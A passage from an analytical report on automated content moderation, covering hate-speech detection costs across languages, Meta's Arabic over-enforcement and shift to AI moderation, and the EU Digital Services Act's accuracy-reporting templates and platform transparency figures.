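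The audit also provides little evidence about over-moderation. Because the records don't show why a tweet disappeared, the team could not calculate how many acceptable tweets Twitter wrongly removed.

### Useful for ranking, unreliable for removal

The team then tested whether AI could have enforced the policy without human reviewers by running Perspective, the most downloaded open classifiers for each language, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the same tweets. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Part of the reason is that hate is so rare, but the classifiers also gave high scores to tweets that were offensive without attacking a protected group. On average, these made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets.

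Simple word searches did badly too. The team searched the full day of tweets for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to exterminate Muslims. Only five of the 90 matches were actually violent hate.

GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate, but it also flagged so many other tweets that its precision was very low. The test put it at some disadvantage. Its prompt defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, while the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence. It also returned only a yes or no rather than a score, so the researchers couldn't set a stricter threshold. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and newer models may do better.

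The classifiers were much better at ranking. Across the languages, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If 290 of 100,000 tweets were hateful, the top 3,200 would contain about 145 of them. A platform that removed all 3,200 would be wrong about 95% of the time. But reviewers who read them would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read tweets at random.

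### How many reviewers each language needs

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which AI ranks tweets and people review them from the top down. Three people read each tweet, and each person reads 100 an hour for eight hours, so each moderator adds about 267 reviewed tweets a day. The ranking multiplies the hate score by log(1 + early engagement), which moves widely seen tweets up. The researchers estimated how much exposure to hate the system would prevent by calculating the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that went to the reviewed ones.

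The estimate is based on the number of moderators X reported for each language in October 2023, and it assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. With that staffing, the system would prevent an average of 24.5% of exposure across the six languages with figures. Reductions would be meaningful in English, French and German, but almost zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

| Language | Share of all tweets | Share that are hateful | Average precision of the best classifier | Hourly wage in the simulation |
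|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.6% | 0.19% | 0.11 | $20.00 |
| Spanish | 6.7% | 0.32% | 0.28 | $10.94 |
| Arabic | 6.6% | 0.25% | 0.08 | $4.53 |
| Portuguese | 5.4% | 0.11% | 0.21 | $9.60 |
| Indonesian | 2.9% | 0.12% | 0.08 | $6.96 |
| Turkish | 2.2% | 0.50% | 0.02 | $5.88 |
| French | 1.6% | 0.60% | 0.31 | $15.67 |
| German | 0.7% | 0.25% | 0.12 | $15.15 |

Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks content by averaging its precision over every level of recall. A random ranking would score about 0.0025 in both German and Arabic, because that is the share of content that is hateful in each language.

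About 1,000 moderators would prevent most exposure to hateful tweets in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many. Volume explains much of the difference. There are more than nine times as many tweets in Arabic, so the same number of moderators can read a share only about a ninth as large. The classifier also ranks hateful Arabic tweets less accurately, so moderators have to read further down its ranking to find them.

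Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderator positions and cost about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, and German about $21 million. If one person read each tweet instead of three, and read 200 an hour, the total for all eight languages would fall to 1.3% of revenue. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets would cost 16.6% of revenue. Two thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, and 11% of hateful tweets got 80% of the engagement, so reviewers can prevent most exposure without finding most hateful tweets.

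Based on the wages, only about 2,000 of the 21,665 positions are for English, French and German combined, and the rest are for the other five languages. The total cost stays below 8% of revenue largely because the simulation sets Arabic moderators' pay at $4.53 an hour. If every moderator earned $20 an hour, the cost would be about 25% of revenue.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. The simulation supports this for English and German, but less so for Arabic and Turkish, where poor ranking is a large part of why so many reviewers are needed.

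The simulation is also optimistic in some respects. It assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and act before a tweet spreads further. It also uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure the result, although that exposure happens before anyone could act. If later engagement follows a different pattern, real reviewers would prevent less exposure.

The paper compares these costs with the largest possible fines, which are 10% of global turnover under the UK's Online Safety Act and were €50 million under the German law in force at the time. It argues that such fines are already high enough to make moderation the rational choice if regulators enforce them. Enforcement would have to be fairly frequent, because a company that saved 1.3% of its revenue every year by not reviewing English tweets would still save more than it paid if it were fined the full 10% only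 once a decade. Germany's law didn't noticeably help, since hateful German tweets were no more likely to disappear than those in languages without such a law.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

A platform can protect a language community poorly from hate and still suspend many of its accounts. By the February check, Twitter had suspended 27% of the Arabic-language accounts in the sample, compared with 11% of the English and 2% of the Spanish accounts. Many of the suspended accounts were probably spam, so this isn't evidence of bias. Better evidence on whether Arabic speakers lose acceptable posts comes from inside Meta.

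In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Palestinian users complained that Facebook and Instagram were silencing them. Meta commissioned a review from BSR, a business and human rights consultancy. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) announced the results in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*. BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected users. It also analysed individual Arabic and Hebrew cases and the enforcement decisions of people and software, which outside researchers normally can't see.

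The review found that Meta removed too much Arabic content and left up too much content that incited violence. According to SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, the review found that Meta's software proactively detected potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. Part of this gap came from Meta's tools, which at the time included a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The actual rates of violations may also have differed between the two languages, but the review also attributed over-enforcement to errors in the Arabic classifiers.

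Human review also caused errors. The Intercept (2022) quotes the finding that Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect, and that it had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle the surge. A contractor's employee put #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, on a list of blocked hashtags because an armed group uses the same name.

Each wrongful removal could also add a "strike" to the user's account, and accumulated strikes made the account's other posts less visible. Suppose, hypothetically, that an account loses visibility after three strikes and its owner writes 100 acceptable posts. If the false-positive rate is 1%, the chance of three or more false strikes is about 8%. If the rate is 4%, the chance is about 77%, nearly ten times as high.

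BSR found no intentional bias in the data it reviewed, according to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*. It did find unintentional bias, in which Meta's policies and practices affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. Some of the over-enforcement came from errors, and some came from how Meta interpreted its legal obligations on terrorism, which better classifiers would not change. Lawfare reported that Meta agreed to implement ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and partly implement four, was still assessing six, and declined one.

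Leaked Facebook documents describe worse performance. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) quotes one that describes the company as "incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic". Wired's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* cites another, from December 2020, according to which algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. Facebook told Wired that the figure was wrong and that it had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

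The 77% most naturally means that about three in four flags were mistakes, a precision of 23%. If one post in a thousand promoted terrorism, flagging posts by coin flip would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so Wired's description of the classifier as worse than a coin flip is unfair. A precision of 23% would still be far too low for automatic removal. According to the same document, nearly half of the disabled advertiser accounts whose owners appealed had been disabled by mistake. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all disabled accounts was probably lower.

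### One rule, unequal sanctions

Surveys can show who has posts removed on platforms that don't release their data. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked people about posts and accounts they had had removed. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than other participants.

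Conservative, transgender and Black participants reported losing different kinds of posts. Conservatives often described removals for misinformation, hate speech or other offensive content. Transgender participants described losing posts about transgender or queer subjects, and posts that followed the rules but that platforms had classed as adult content. Black participants often described losing posts about racism or racial justice. The researchers conclude that conservatives had mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while the other two groups had often lost posts that were allowed or fell into grey areas. The evidence is limited to what participants remembered and chose to report.

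In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues followed 9,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags supporting either Donald Trump or Joe Biden before the 2020 US election. By the following summer, Twitter had suspended about 20% of the Trump supporters and 4.5% of the Biden supporters. But the Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did. The researchers found a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

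A rule that ignores politics can produce such a gap. In another invented example, each low-quality link carries a 1% chance of suspension, whoever shares it. Someone who shares 20 such links then has an 18% chance of being suspended, and someone who shares four has a 4% chance. If members of one party typically share 20 and members of the other share four, the rule will suspend members of the first party at more than four times the rate. As in the mathematics of error rates, the difference in outcomes comes from a difference in base rates.

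The study therefore undermines the argument that unequal suspensions alone prove political bias, but it doesn't show that Twitter was neutral. The researchers couldn't see why Twitter suspended each account, and Trump supporters' accounts were also more likely to look automated, which is another possible reason for suspension. A test for bias would have to compare conservatives and liberals who behaved in the same way, and there may be few liberals who share a lot of low-quality news.

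People also disagree about what counts as neutral, and someone can accept that a platform applied its rule evenly but still think the rule was bad. A platform chooses which conduct to punish, and a rule against low-quality news will lead to more penalties for whichever group shares more of it. Republicans also rated these sites poorly, so liberal experts are not the only people who dislike them. But the ratings apply to whole sites, so an accurate story from a disreputable site counts against the person who shares it.

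Haimson and colleagues heard from transgender and Black users, whose removed posts had often followed the rules. Different rates of rule-breaking can explain a gap in justified sanctions, but they explain these removals much less well.

A similar dispute reached Brazil's electoral court in October 2026. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its reach and favouring his rival, Flávio Bolsonaro. A newspaper reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that the errors had varied by candidate, which weakened that explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment as well. With only two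 campaigns to compare, the pattern of restrictions isn't enough to distinguish bias from a fault that happened to affect one side more. The court ordered Meta to explain how its AI treats content about each candidate, which would be more useful evidence.

### Fewer removals, then more automation

Meta has changed its moderation twice since January 2025, in different directions. It first cut back by ending its US fact-checking programme, loosening its rules on hateful conduct and focusing automated enforcement on illegal content and the most severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said this had halved enforcement mistakes in the US while the prevalence of violations stayed mostly the same. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in mistakes at more than 75%.

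Fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean better judgement, because total removals also fell by as much as 50%, according to eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If a platform goes from 1,000 removals to 500 and a tenth are mistaken both times, mistakes fall from 100 to 50, but the platform also removes 450 fewer real violations. The stable prevalence of violating content is somewhat reassuring, but looser rules also mean that fewer posts count as violations.

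In March 2026, Meta began to expand automation again, this time with more advanced AI. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) said it would deploy the systems over several years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. In an early test, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts.

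By June, language models had already replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report that Wallace cites, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* notes that the models, like Meta's older classifiers, learn from human reviewers' past decisions.

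Meta's main evidence is its report that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers remove 110,000 posts, of which 100,000 really break the rules. On the simplest reading of Meta's figures, the AI would find 110,000 violations and wrongly remove 8,700 posts instead of 10,000. The share of removals that were correct would rise from 90.9% to 92.7%, a modest improvement.

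The average could still hide a serious decline in accuracy for some users. If the AI made 20% fewer mistakes than humans on nine tenths of cases and 50% more on the rest, and human error rates were the same in both groups, the overall reduction would be 13%. The remaining tenth could be the cases in languages with little training data. If automation also let Meta make 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes would be about the same as before.

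Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the company's AI moderation often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). One called the situation "really a mess". Some teams had lost about half of their staff, and employees said it had become harder for affected users to reach someone who could help. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that people who wrongly lost their accounts could often appeal only to AI.

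The *Guardian* also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary by the news site bdnews24. The monthly rate was about six times as high in 2026. But the count depends on who knows about the group and reports to it, and it doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes or how many involved the new models.

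Prominent errors don't always come from the new language models. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta said its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly suspended the account. If that is right, the mistake isn't evidence of how well language models judge posts, though it was still a failure of automation that hurt the organisers.

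Both accounts could be accurate. Employees and campaigners mostly see the cases that go wrong, which are often political or in languages other than English, while Meta reports an average over all cases. Meta's published precision figures somewhat support its account. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. According to Social Media Today, Meta reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. Precision on Instagram seems to have improved during the change, but many other things changed over the same period.

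### What data would settle the dispute

The most convincing test would randomly assign review requests to language models or to people, because a platform might otherwise give the models the easy cases and people the hard ones. Independent experts who speak the language of the content would then judge a sample of the decisions without knowing whether a model or a person made each one.

Meta would have to publish the results separately by language, by rule and, where possible, by the group a post concerns, which takes large samples. If people are wrong in 10% of decisions and the models in 8.7%, which is 13% fewer errors, the test would need about 7,900 decisions from each in every language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference there. Much smaller samples would be enough to reveal the large failures that employees describe.

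According to *Precision* (2025), Meta already estimates precision by relabelling samples of removed content in several languages, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. It could publish those results by language and show whether a model or a person made each decision. It should also report short-term peaks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. A quarterly average would barely show such a failure, even if it happened on election day.

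Meta could count missed violations using the samples it already labels to estimate prevalence. But it is starting to use AI for that estimate too. If similar models remove posts and measure how many violations remain, an attack they can't recognise will be missing from both counts.

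## What platforms must disclose and what their figures show

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, and the largest ones must do so for each official EU language. These are some of the figures that could help settle the dispute over Meta's automation. The first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026, and seven of the eight largest social media platforms put their software's accuracy above 90%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the rules let each company choose which posts it uses to measure accuracy.

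### What EU law requires

Four articles of the Act matter most for automated moderation. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* outlines most of these duties:

- Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year. It must describe any automated moderation, its purposes and safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small firms are exempt.
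- Article 17 requires a statement of reasons for each user whose content or account the platform restricts. The statement must mention any use of automation.
- Article 24(5) requires online platforms to file those statements, without personal data, in a public database that the Commission has run since September 2023.
- Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months, and to break the accuracy indicators down by official language.

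The Digital Services Act does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warned that companies could therefore choose whichever measure suited them best. The European Commission partly addressed this in November 2024 with reporting templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Since July 2025, platforms have had to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system, in a machine-readable file. They must also explain how they calculated the figures and estimate how much of what people view is illegal or breaks the rules.

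The templates require platforms to report precision, recall and accuracy "for automatically removed content", which makes sense only for precision. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts and 960 of them broke the rules. Precision is 96%. Recall is automatically 100%, because misses are rule-breaking posts that stayed up, and the calculation includes none of those. Accuracy is also 96%, because without posts that stayed up, it is calculated the same way as precision. To get a meaningful recall figure, a platform has to examine posts that stayed up, and the templates don't specify which ones.

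The instructions contain one sentence on fairness between groups of people. Platforms should describe, "where possible", how accuracy varies between groups, "such as demographic categories or types of products". A platform that doesn't record its users' ethnicity or religion can reply that a comparison was not possible. The language breakdown is a firmer duty, but it covers only the EU's 24 official languages, which don't include Arabic or Turkish, although many people in the EU speak them. The problems with Arabic that BSR found at Meta would not appear in the language figures, even if they also affected users in Europe.

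Companies often object that disclosure helps people evade moderation. A spammer who knew the exact threshold or the list of blocked words could write to avoid detection. The templates ask for a description of the software's settings, but this need not include exact values, and overall error rates are much less useful to a spammer. A low recall figure for one language could show people where abuse is likely to stay up, though some will already know, as some of the Quechua speakers who talked to Elswah and colleagues did.

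### The first harmonised reports

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. They counted four platforms that gave accuracy figures by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, LinkedIn 22 and X seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which is listed elsewhere as reporting by country.

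Country figures are a poor substitute for figures by language, because a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. Pinterest's posts are mostly images, which may be why it left out the language breakdown.

The overall figures also contain a clue about how each platform measured them. For every violation in a test sample, a classifier makes (1 − recall) misses and recall × (1 − precision)/precision wrongful flags. All the errors together make up 1 − accuracy of the sample. The share of the sample that broke the rules is therefore:

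share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

The last column of the table applies this formula to the figures Trujillo and colleagues collected. The calculation assumes that a platform's three figures describe the same posts.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
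| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

On these figures, about three quarters of the posts in X's sample broke the rules, as did nearly all of those in TikTok's. The share in ordinary traffic is far lower, so the samples probably came from posts that software or users had already flagged. If so, they left out the violations nobody noticed, which would make recall look high.

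The same problem affects precision. X's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. If its software had the same recall and false-positive rate on 10,000 ordinary posts, 100 of which broke the rules, it would catch 99 violations and wrongly flag about 59 acceptable posts. Its precision would then be 63% instead of the reported 99.8%.

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have the lowest recall. Their implied shares of violations are close to what a sample of all posts might contain, so their low recall may come from more realistic samples. Facebook's software caught about half of the violations. YouTube's caught three in 2,000, yet YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9%, which a classifier that flagged nothing would also have achieved.

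YouTube's recall is so low that the platform may be counting something unusual, such as only removals in which no person took part. Trujillo and colleagues say the contrast with its near-perfect recall for ads raises doubts about whether the figures are comparable.

Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all describe the same posts. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%, whatever the share of violations. Snapchat may have averaged results from several systems or countries. Other platforms may have done the same, which would make the shares of violations implied by their figures less reliable too.

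Critics who regard transparency reports as a show for regulators can cite these results. A regulator who ranked the platforms by recall on users' posts would put X first and YouTube last, and might only be rewarding the company with the easiest sample. But the templates exposed this problem by requiring all three measures. Under the Act's original wording, YouTube could have published only its accuracy.

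Figures from the same company also need careful comparison. Facebook's 96% precision is higher than the 91% that Meta gave for the platform at the end of June 2026, but both can be right. The first figure covers automated moderation in the EU in late 2025, and the second covers enforcement worldwide, including decisions by people.

### Counting the violations that stayed up

Wei and colleagues tested ways to measure recall using a deliberately crude filter, which removes any comment that contains one of ten words. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from the Civil Comments dataset, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, even though it missed two thirds of the toxic comments and 42% of its removals were mistakes.

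Precision is the easier of the other two measures to estimate, because a platform can have people judge a random sample of its removals. The filter removed about 57,000 comments with 58% precision, so about 33,000 of them were toxic.

Recall also depends on how many toxic comments are still up, which no platform knows exactly. To estimate the number, a platform has to have people judge a random sample of the comments that the filter left up, then scale up the result. In this case, 4.1% of about 1.64 million remaining comments were toxic, or about 67,000. Adding the 33,000 toxic comments that the filter caught gives a total of about 100,000, so recall is about 33%.

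A sample of posts that users had reported would give a different result because it would leave out abuse that nobody reported, such as attacks in a group whose members all approve of them. Wei and colleagues note that the Act could support either kind of sample. The Act also doesn't specify whether annotators should judge the sample against the law or the platform's own rules. Wei and colleagues consider the platform's rules more practical because moderators already apply them, while annotators without legal training would need clear guidelines to identify illegal speech.

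The paper also gives a legal reason to report both precision and recall. Each wrongful removal interferes with freedom of expression, and each missed attack is a failure to protect someone from discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both interests. A single figure would hide which interest a platform had favoured when it set its threshold.

#### What a recall figure costs

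The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so the EU can't impose a reporting duty whose cost is out of proportion. Measuring recall can be expensive because missed violations are rare. Suppose a platform wants to estimate the share *p* of violations among the posts left up, with a 95% chance of being within a fifth of the true value. It needs a random sample of about:

*n* = (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − *p*)/*p*

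Estimating the share of remaining posts that break the rules to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes a random sample whose size depends on how rare violations are. If one remaining post in ten breaks the rules, the sample must include about 865 posts. If one in 100 does, it must include about 9,500, and if one in 1,000 does, about 96,000.

Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling to reduce the number of posts that people must label. A classifier first sorts the posts into bins by score, and people then label a random sample from each bin. Suppose 90% of the posts fall in a low-scoring bin where 0.2% of the sample breaks the rules, and the rest fall in a high-scoring bin where 10% does. The estimate for all the posts is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.18%. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still make the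 judgements and the low-scoring bins stay in the sample.

In the best case, stratified sampling halved the number of labels needed for the Civil Comments test. The researchers also tried it on six Reddit forums, labelling about 400 comments in each. They estimated that moderators had removed at most 10% of personal attacks in r/politics and at most 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because they couldn't read the removed comments and counted every one as a personal attack. The r/legaladvice figure is probably much too high, since that forum's moderators also remove many off-topic comments.

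A rough calculation suggests that the largest platforms can afford this. Labelling 96,000 posts in each of 24 languages means about 2.3 million judgements. Tonneau and colleagues' simulation assumed that a person labels 100 posts an hour and used wages of up to $20 an hour. At that speed and the highest wage, the labelling would cost about $460,000 per report, or about $1.4 million if three people judged each post. Stratified sampling would reduce the cost. Rare violations would increase it, because ten times as many labels are needed if only one remaining post in 10,000 breaks a rule. Mid-sized platforms would have more reason to object to the cost, but only very large ones have to report by language.

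### What the statements database shows

The database of statements of reasons gives more detail than the reports, with one record for each moderation decision. The eight platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. A statement gives the kind of restriction, the grounds for it and the role of automation, but it doesn't include the post.

Leaving out the post protects people's privacy, particularly when a platform has removed intimate images or wrongly accused someone of a crime, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the decision was right. To address this, the DSA lets approved researchers apply for internal data. The public database also has no entries for posts that stayed up, so nobody can use it to calculate a false-positive rate or a miss rate for any group or language.

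The database makes it possible to check the companies' reports. The table compares the two sources' counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their own rules. These counts should match.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
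| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

X files statements only about illegal content. It describes the content as synthetic media in almost all of its roughly 220,000 statements, and in practically all of them it reports acting without automation on the day the user posted. Trujillo and colleagues find that implausible. They graded the quality of reporting from 1 to 5. X's statements got a 1, while its report got 4.67, tying with Facebook and Instagram for the highest grade. The report got full marks for completeness although it covers only seven languages. These grades don't measure how well the companies moderate.

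The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions in the database as partly automated, while its report showed very high levels of full automation. If the notices to users contained the same descriptions, many people never learned that their posts were removed without human involvement.

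Trujillo and colleagues can't determine which source is more accurate, or why they differ. Separate teams may prepare the sources, or companies may interpret terms such as "partially automated" differently. Comparing platforms using the database is therefore risky.

#### Automation by language

Comparisons within one platform are somewhat safer, because the company is more likely to have labelled its decisions consistently. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses the database to calculate the share of automated decisions in each language and flags gaps above a chosen limit. The paper tests it on decisions from the Google Play app store in December 2025.

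Software consistently made more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content. For German, the share varied widely from day to day and often fell below 80%, but approached 100% at weekends, plausibly because German-speaking moderators don't work then. Whether a person looks at a German review or app may therefore depend on the day.

The researchers suggest that the language of the content and the day of the week may therefore affect the quality of moderation. But the data show only whether a person or software made each decision, not whether it was correct. More human review in German could mean better decisions, or that the software handles German badly and passes more cases to people. The mix of content may also change at weekends. To find out whether German speakers are better or worse off, someone would have to check whether a sample of the decisions was correct.

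#### Moderation around an election

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, used the database to study the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They analysed 1.58 billion statements from the same eight platforms between March and October that year. Platforms had described special measures for the elections in their risk assessments, with the most extensive at Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, but the statements showed no meaningful change in moderation around the vote.

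Tessa and colleagues leave open whether the platforms changed little or whether the structure of the database hid what they did. A platform that removed more false claims about voting but filed the removals under a general breach of its terms would leave little trace of the change in the database. Some election measures, such as showing users official voting information, don't restrict any content and so don't produce statements.

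Late filing would also make it hard to monitor an election as it happens. In the second half of 2025, TikTok filed nothing on 36 days and X filed nothing on 52. The median delay between a decision and its appearance in the database was about 18 days for TikTok and 31 for X, although the Act requires platforms to file "without undue delay".

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for breaching transparency duties. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and that its public archive of advertisements was unreliable and hard to use. The third breach concerned researchers' access to data.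 The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that X had 90 working days to fix the problems with the archive and researchers' access.

X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the American government applied to join the case on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

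TikTok avoided an adverse decision over its own advertising archive by making binding commitments, which the Commission accepted the day it fined X. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data.

Meta has since settled a different part of its case by promising to make it easier for users to report illegal content and contest moderation decisions. The European Commission accepted these commitments (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). *Από τα 20 κλικ στα 2* (2026), a Greek news report published by iefimerida.gr on 30 November 2026, says that the commitments spare Meta a possible fine. Three days later, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily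 finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That case concerns how Meta assesses and reduces risks, so it would not lead to better error figures either.

None of these decisions concerns the error rates in a moderation report. The clearest failures should be fairly easy to correct, since a regulator needs no new law to tell a platform to report by language instead of country. Trujillo and colleagues propose that software should check every report against the template before publication. The software could also apply the formula above and flag figures that can't all describe the same sample, such as Snapchat's. The choice of sample is harder to fix, because a platform that measures recall only on reported posts may not be breaking any explicit instruction. The Commission would have to specify the sample, which it could do by revising the templates.

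### Disclosure laws in the United States and Britain

In the United States, similar duties face the constitutional objection that they compel speech. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and harassment. X sued, and in September 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that these reporting duties probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that the law required more than neutral facts about a service, because a company that explains what it counts as hate speech is expressing an opinion on a controversial political question. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

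New York passed a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, which its governor signed in December 2024. It requires large platforms to report on how they handle hate speech, disinformation and other categories of content. X challenged it in June 2025 with much the same argument. Supporters of such laws reply that companies remain free to set their own rules and only have to tell the public what those rules are and how they apply them.

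The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would also raise problems for the EU templates, which sort moderation decisions into categories that include disinformation and hate speech. The reasoning applies less clearly to error rates, because a company can measure precision and recall against its own rules without adopting the government's definition of hate speech or justifying its own. But publishing a recall figure for hate speech could still push a company to remove more of it, including speech that American law protects. A court might therefore accept a duty to publish precision more readily than a duty to publish recall by category.

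In 2022 the US appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that Florida probably couldn't require platforms to give users a thorough explanation for every removal, because the number of removals would make this too burdensome. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2024 for other reasons. Platforms in the EU now file hundreds of millions of statements explaining their moderation decisions every six months, which partly answers the concern about burden. But these are standardised records with little detail, far less than Florida had asked for.

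Britain gives its regulator more control over what companies disclose. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, sends a yearly notice to every platform in certain categories, which are based mainly on size and features. The notice specifies what the platform must publish, which can include how common illegal content is and how many users are likely to have seen it. Ofcom must also publish its own report on what it learns from these disclosures.

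Companies' figures are harder to compare if Ofcom asks each one for something different, and the value of this approach depends on how demanding Ofcom is. The advantage is that Ofcom can adapt its questions to each service and change them the following year. If a platform reported near-perfect recall from a sample of flagged posts, Ofcom could require it to repeat the measurement on a random sample of all its users' posts.

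## Explanations, appeals and outside review

Someone whose post has been removed will want to know why and whether anyone will review the decision. A platform-wide error rate is little help with either question. Most research on explanations and appeals has measured whether users feel fairly treated. Determining whether they were treated fairly is harder because someone has to check the decisions.

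### What an explanation changes

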